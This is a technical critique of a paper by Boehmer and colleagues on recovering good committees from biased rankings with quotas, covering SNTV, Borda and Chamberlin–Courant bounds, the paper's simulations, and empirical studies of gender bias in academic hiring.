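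Caragiannis and Micha also found that asking each voter to approve a random number of candidates reduces the number of votes needed to a polynomial. This helps explain Borda's advantage. A candidate's Borda points equal the number of cut-offs, from the top 1 to the top m − 1, that the candidate passes, so approval votes with a cut-off drawn uniformly from this range give the same order as Borda on average.

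### When too few rankings make a quota useless

An exponential upper bound does not show that a rule actually needs so many rankings. For this, Boehmer and colleagues prove an impossibility result, Theorem 6.3. Let ζ be the highest expected observed score of any disadvantaged candidate alone, and let τ_min be the smallest score above zero that a single candidate can earn from one ranking. The theorem has three conditions:

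- ζ is less than τ_min.
- The committee is small compared with the disadvantaged group.
- The number of rankings is small compared with τ_min / (mζ).

Under these conditions, with probability at least 0.9, no quota helps find the good disadvantaged candidates. Some committees with ℓ disadvantaged members include none of the disadvantaged candidates in the optimum. For every ℓ, the committee with the highest observed score does almost no better on the latent rankings than the best of these.

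In the proof, a candidate who scores at all in a ranking scores at least τ_min, so the probability of scoring is at most ζ/τ_min. There are n rankings and at most m disadvantaged candidates, so if mnζ/τ_min is close to zero, it is very likely that every disadvantaged candidate has a total score of zero. Their observed scores are then identical, and filling any quota means choosing among them at random. Because the group is much larger than the committee, a random choice includes few of the candidates who belong on it.

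The published proof makes the slightly stronger claim that the random choice will probably include none of the good disadvantaged candidates. This would require k², not just k, to be small compared with the group's size, |G2|. The conclusion still holds for SNTV, because a random choice includes on average at most a share k/|G2| of these candidates.

The argument works well for SNTV because a candidate earns either one point or none. This makes τ_min equal to 1, and in the equal-value example ζ is θ^|G1| / m. The theorem then applies whenever the number of rankings is small compared with θ^(−|G1|). With 25 candidates in each group and θ = 0.5, there is a 98.5% chance that no disadvantaged candidate comes first in any of a million rankings.

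The loss can be large. In the earlier SNTV example, five of the ten best candidates are disadvantaged, each group has 100 candidates, and θ = 0.4. If the correct quota of five disadvantaged candidates is filled at random, it includes an average of only 0.25 top-ten candidates. The committee then gets about 52% of the optimum, barely more than the 50% it would get without a quota.

### Where the impossibility proof stops

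Boehmer and colleagues also apply Theorem 6.3 to the Chamberlin–Courant rule and conclude that, like SNTV, it needs at least on the order of θ^(−(m−1)) rankings, up to a polynomial. The exponent for SNTV should again be |G1|, but the number of rankings needed is still exponential. The theorem does not apply to Chamberlin–Courant, which does not meet its conditions.

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a committee of one scores its member's Borda points, and only the candidate in last place gets zero. Two candidates cannot both be last in the same ranking, so if there are at least two disadvantaged candidates, at least one of them gets points and the event the proof depends on cannot occur.

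The condition on ζ fails too. Even if every ranker puts the whole disadvantaged group at the bottom, its members' scores in each ranking add up to at least 0 + 1 + … + (|G2| − 1), so at least one member averages (|G2| − 1)/2 or more. If the group has three or more members, that average is at least 1, which is the smallest score above zero, so ζ cannot be below that score. In the example with 25 candidates in each group, ζ is 18.25 and τ_min / (mζ) is about 1/900, so the theorem would apply only to far less than one ranking.

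The error seems to come from a comparison between ζ and α. Boehmer and colleagues state that under Chamberlin–Courant, ζ is no greater than the smallest amount a member of the best committee adds to a committee of all the other candidates. That amount is tiny, because a candidate adds to such a committee only in rankings that place the candidate first. But ζ measures what a candidate scores alone, and with diminishing returns, a candidate scores at least as much alone as it adds to a committee.

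Boehmer and colleagues have proved that an exponential number of rankings is sufficient for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, but not that it is necessary, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Their greedy algorithm chooses the disadvantaged members first, so it compares each of them only with other disadvantaged candidates, whose relative order does not depend on θ. In the example, a second disadvantaged member ranks above the first in half of the rankings and adds an average of 6.4 points per ranking. By contrast, α reflects a candidate's contribution to a committee that already includes all the advantaged candidates, which the algorithm never has to estimate for a disadvantaged candidate. A proof based on the comparisons the algorithm makes might reduce the requirement to a polynomial number.

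The theorem fails for Borda for the same reasons, so it does not establish the lower bound of order θ⁻¹ that Boehmer and colleagues give for that rule. This does not affect the contrast between SNTV and Borda, which needs only a lower bound for SNTV and an upper bound for Borda.

That contrast concerns the scores used to make the selection, and a department can select by one set of scores and judge the result by another. In the utility-based model, a candidate with a higher intrinsic value has at least as high an expected latent score under every rule in the paper, so a department that cares about latent first places could fill the quota by Borda points. The rankings contain the information needed to find the good disadvantaged candidates, but SNTV discards most of it.

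### Why curvature misses the difference

Curvature is a standard measure of diminishing returns for submodular functions. Each candidate's ratio is the score they add to a committee of everyone else, divided by the score they get alone. The curvature is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) extends the measure to functions that can decrease as a set grows, and keeps this definition for functions that never do.

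Curvature helps predict how well a greedy algorithm performs when the score is known exactly. According to *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (2013), the guarantee for choosing a set of limited size improves from the usual 63% to (1 − e^(−κ))/κ, where κ is the curvature. As κ approaches zero, the guarantee approaches 100%.

The curvature is zero exactly when scores simply add up, as they do under both SNTV and Borda. Boehmer and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot distinguish the two rules. Their α has a similar numerator, but they divide it by the score for first place instead of the candidate's own score. With five candidates of equal value in each group and θ = 0.5, a disadvantaged candidate adds 0.003 points per ranking under SNTV and 3.25 under Borda, whether or not other candidates are selected. The ratio is therefore 1 and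 the curvature zero under both rules. Dividing by the score for first place, which is 1 under SNTV and 9 under Borda, gives 0.003 and 0.36.

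## Simulations, and what is known of real rankers

Boehmer and colleagues proved the contrast between SNTV and Borda for the utility-based model, in which bias shrinks the values of disadvantaged candidates. Their simulations use the swapping-based model, where bias directly moves candidates up and down the ranking.

### Bias as a series of swaps

The model turns a latent ranking into an observed one in t steps. Each step swaps a randomly chosen pair in which a disadvantaged candidate ranks above an advantaged one. The probability of choosing a pair is proportional to φ^d, where d is how many places apart the two candidates are and φ is a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a pair of neighbours is twice as likely to be swapped as a pair two places apart.

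With one swap and φ = 0.5, the rankings in the earlier three-candidate example change like this (d1 and d2 are disadvantaged, and a is advantaged):

| Latent ranking | Share of rankers | Observed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| d2, d1, a | 97% | d2, a, d1 (two thirds of the time) or a, d1, d2 (one third) |
| d1, a, d2 | 2% | a, d1, d2 |
| d2, a, d1 | 1% | a, d2, d1 |

The rule in the example counts how often each candidate ranks in the top two. By this count, d1 is slightly ahead of d2 in the latent rankings. In the observed rankings, d1 falls to 34% and d2 only to 66%, because d1 usually ranks just above the advantaged candidate.

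The reversal depends on the scoring rule. Under Borda, d2 averages 1.96 latent points and d1 averages 1.01, because d2 usually comes first. The observed averages are 1.30 for d2 and 0.34 for d1, so d2 stays ahead.

The paper's summary table for this model is misleading because it gives β and γ as 1 − Θ(φt), which suggests that bias disappears as φ approaches zero. But t swaps take place whatever φ is, and a small φ only makes them shorter. The full lemma also divides by the sum of φ^d over all eligible pairs. When φ is small, this sum is proportional to φ, so the factors of φ cancel.

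The table also lists the same α for SNTV, Borda and the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which would mean that all three need equally many rankings. In the full lemma, however, α is close to its value without bias, and that value differs between rules. If all rankings of 50 candidates are equally likely, it is 0.02 for SNTV and 0.5 for Borda. The number of rankings in Theorem 4.2 is proportional to 1/α², so it is 625 times as large for SNTV as for Borda. This is a theoretical reason to expect Borda to do better in this model too, although the gap is far smaller than the exponential one in the utility-based model.

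### The simulation

Boehmer and colleagues simulated 25, 50 or 100 rankers choosing a committee of ten from 50 candidates. (The paper once calls the 50 candidates "voters" by mistake.) They divided the candidates at random into two groups of 25, set φ to 0.5 and generated the latent rankings in four ways:

- Under impartial culture, every possible ranking is equally likely.
- In the Mallows model, as before, rankings are noisy copies of one central ranking.
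- In the urn model, each ranking drawn goes back into the urn with extra copies, so later rankers tend to repeat earlier ones.
- In the single-peaked model, the candidates stand along a line. Each ranker has a random favourite and adds the others outwards from there, choosing the next one to the left or the right at random.

They varied the number of swaps from zero to a maximum set separately for each ranking. The maximum is the number of pairs with a disadvantaged candidate above an advantaged one, about 312 on average. A swap between neighbours removes one such pair, so it would take exactly this many neighbour swaps to put every advantaged candidate above every disadvantaged one. A swap across d places removes d pairs. With φ = 0.5, swaps initially cover nearly two places on average, so the two groups are completely separated well before the number of swaps reaches the maximum.

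With a quota, Borda recovered more than 99% of the optimum in every simulation. SNTV did worse than Borda in every setting and fell as low as 75%, although it improved with more rankers.

Even 75% is higher than one would expect for SNTV under the strongest bias. Once the groups have separated completely, no disadvantaged candidate comes first in any ranking, so SNTV can only fill the quota at random. First places also become a poor guide for choosing among the advantaged candidates, because about half of those places would have gone to disadvantaged candidates without the bias. Under impartial culture with 25 rankers, a quota of five would then recover about 57% of the optimum on average, and no fixed quota would recover more than about 63%.

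Boehmer and colleagues do not say how they set the quota. If they used the latent rankings to find the best quota for each simulated panel, which a real department could not do, this could explain part of the difference.

### How far the simulation supports the theory

The percentages for the two rules are not directly comparable, because even a committee chosen at random gets a large share of the optimum under Borda. Under impartial culture, the shares for a random committee are approximately:

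| Rankers | SNTV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | 86% |
| 50 | 40% | 90% |
| 100 | 49% | 92% |

Borda's figures are high because no candidate is really better than any other under impartial culture. Each candidate averages 24.5 points per ranking, and with 25 rankers the luckiest ten average only about 28.5. First places are rarer, so luck creates much larger relative differences under SNTV.

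With 25 rankers, a Borda committee at 99% of the optimum has closed about 93% of the gap between a random committee and the best one. An SNTV committee at 75% would have closed about 63%. Borda is still clearly better, but SNTV's loss is about five times as large as Borda's on this scale, compared with 25 times in the raw percentages.

The simulation also goes far beyond the conditions of the paper's swapping lemmas, which require φ to be less than 1/t and so allow only one swap when φ = 0.5. Under impartial culture, the single-swap lemma limits the average change in any candidate's Borda score to about 17%. For SNTV, the same formula gives a bound of more than 400%, which is too large to be informative.

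Theorem 4.2 also does not explain why Borda does so well with 25 to 100 rankers. For ten places and 50 candidates, the theorem requires about ten million rankings to guarantee 99% of the optimum with a 10% chance of failure, even if α and β are both 1 and γ does not raise the number. With the γ that the paper's summary table gives for Borda in the utility-based model, and the unspecified constants set to 1, the number rises to about 3 × 10¹¹. With the larger exponent in the formal lemma, it is about 8 × 10¹⁴.

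The simulations are therefore separate evidence that Borda does better than SNTV, in conditions the proofs do not cover. They can't confirm that SNTV needs exponentially many rankings, because they all have 50 candidates. Testing that would require increasing the number of candidates and measuring how many rankers each rule needs to reach the same quality.

Boehmer and colleagues have published their code, so others could run this test. The user supplies Python functions that compute a committee's score and generate latent and observed rankings. The user also chooses the numbers of candidates, rankers and places. The program estimates α from averages over simulated rankings and, for any chosen β, searches for a γ that satisfies the smoothness condition. It gives confidence intervals for these estimates and also estimates the share of the optimum that a quota recovers.

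The Chamberlin–Courant rule would be useful to simulate because the published simulations leave it out and the paper's proof that it needs exponentially many rankings does not work. Estimating the share of the optimum would be easier than estimating β and γ, because the smoothness condition covers every committee a candidate could join. For each pair among 50 candidates, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) such committees. SNTV and Borda avoid this problem because a candidate adds the same score to every committee.

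### Evidence from real rankers

None of the simulations uses real rankings, so they cannot show whether people are biased in the way either model assumes. The utility-based model assumes that each ranker discounts every disadvantaged candidate by the same factor, and Theorem 4.2 requires rankers to judge independently.

One of the experiments Boehmer and colleagues cite as evidence of bias is by Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012), in *Science faculty’s subtle gender biases favor male students*. They asked 127 biology, chemistry and physics professors in the United States to assess the same application for a laboratory manager job, with a man's name on it for 63 of them and a woman's for the other 64. The professors rated the man as more competent and more employable, and offered him an average starting salary of $30,238, compared with $26,508 for the woman. Male and female professors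 showed the same bias.

The gap in employability ratings was 0.75 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the woman would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the man about 30% of the time. In the utility-based model, a disadvantaged candidate ranks above an equally good advantaged one equally often when θ is about 0.6. With 25 candidates of equal value in each group, a given disadvantaged candidate would then come first in only about one ranking in 18 million, so bias of this size would be a serious problem for SNTV.

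The experiment cannot show whether the discount is uniform, because each professor saw only one application. The discount might be smaller or larger for strong female applicants than for average ones. A later experiment by Eaton, Saunders and colleagues (2019), reported in *How Gender and Race Stereotypes Impact the Advancement of Scholars in STEM*, has the same limitation, because each of its 251 physics and biology professors read just one of eight CVs that differed only in the candidate's gender and race.

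Moss-Racusin and colleagues found that the discount varied between professors. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring subtle sexism gave the woman lower ratings, but their scores did not predict how they rated the man. In the utility-based model, this variation does little harm under Borda, because it does not affect how each ranker compares women with one another. A ranker who discounted some women more than others would do more harm.

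Later evidence casts doubt on the direction of the bias. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* reports a meta-analysis and three replications that used the same materials and larger samples. The original result did not replicate. The biases consistently favoured the woman, but they were smaller than the original bias in favour of the man.

An experiment by Williams and Ceci is closer to the theory's setting because it asked for rankings. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* describes how 873 faculty members in economics, psychology, biology and engineering ranked two finalists for an assistant professorship who differed only in gender. They preferred the woman by two to one, except for male economists, who showed no preference. In the utility-based model, odds of two to one between equal candidates correspond to a θ of about 0.67, applied to the men.

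If the panel is biased in favour of women, requiring a minimum number of women does not correct the bias, because women would usually exceed the minimum anyway and the panel would still pass over men who belong on the committee. The theory assumes that we know which group is disadvantaged, but in academic science that seems to depend on the period, the field and the type of decision. According to *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence*, biases exist in many parts of science, but most have weakened in recent decades, and in some disciplines in the United States appointments now favour women.

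These experiments used hypothetical candidates. In *Committees with implicit biases promote fewer women*, Régner, Huguet and colleagues (2019) studied two consecutive years of real decisions by 40 French committees that select researchers for elite positions. Committee members took a test of how readily they associate science with men, and answered questions about why there are fewer women in science.

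On average, the committees showed no bias. Women made up about 36% of both the candidates and those selected. A stronger association of science with men predicted that a committee would select fewer women only if the committee also tended not to believe that women face external barriers such as discrimination. This relationship appeared in the second year's selections, after adjusting for the first year's decisions.

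This evidence is fairly weak. The study was correlational, and Régner and colleagues acknowledge that 40 committees are too few to detect such an effect reliably. Without the adjustment for the first year, the pattern was statistically significant on only one of their four measures of selection.

If the pattern is real, bias differs between committees, and a single quota would suit some of them better than others. In the second year, 20 of the 40 committees selected women at a lower rate than men. A quota equal to women's share of the candidates could have changed the outcome in up to half of them, even though there was no bias on average.

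The French committees also clearly violate the independence assumption. Each has about 20 members, who discuss every candidate and then try to agree on a final list, so the result is one joint decision instead of 20 independent rankings. To use the theory, a committee would have to collect its members' rankings before the discussion.

Automated rankers raise a different problem. Boehmer and colleagues cite Amazon's former résumé-screening tool as an example of software that favoured men. If an employer used one language model to rank the same applicants a hundred times, the rankings might well be independent draws from one distribution, as the theorem requires. But if the model consistently ranks a particular woman too low among the women, every run will tend to repeat that error, as in the earlier case of a low β.

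To test the utility-based model directly, researchers would need several people to rank the same large pool independently, with strong and weak candidates in both groups. If they assigned names to the applications at random, they could compare how people rank the same application with and without a name associated with a disadvantaged group. This would show whether the discount is uniform and whether it preserves the order within each group.

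Elections come closer to the theory's setting, since they have many voters and usually a secret ballot. *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (2022), by Florian Evéquoz, Johan Rochel, Vijay Keswani and Celis, is a case study of a primary election. Boehmer and colleagues cite it to support their points that organisers can know candidates' groups in advance and that voters' latent rankings may favour neither group. Votes alone cannot show that latent rankings are neutral, because an election reveals only observed preferences. If women receive fewer votes than men, the cause may be bias, or voters may have preferred the men for other reasons.
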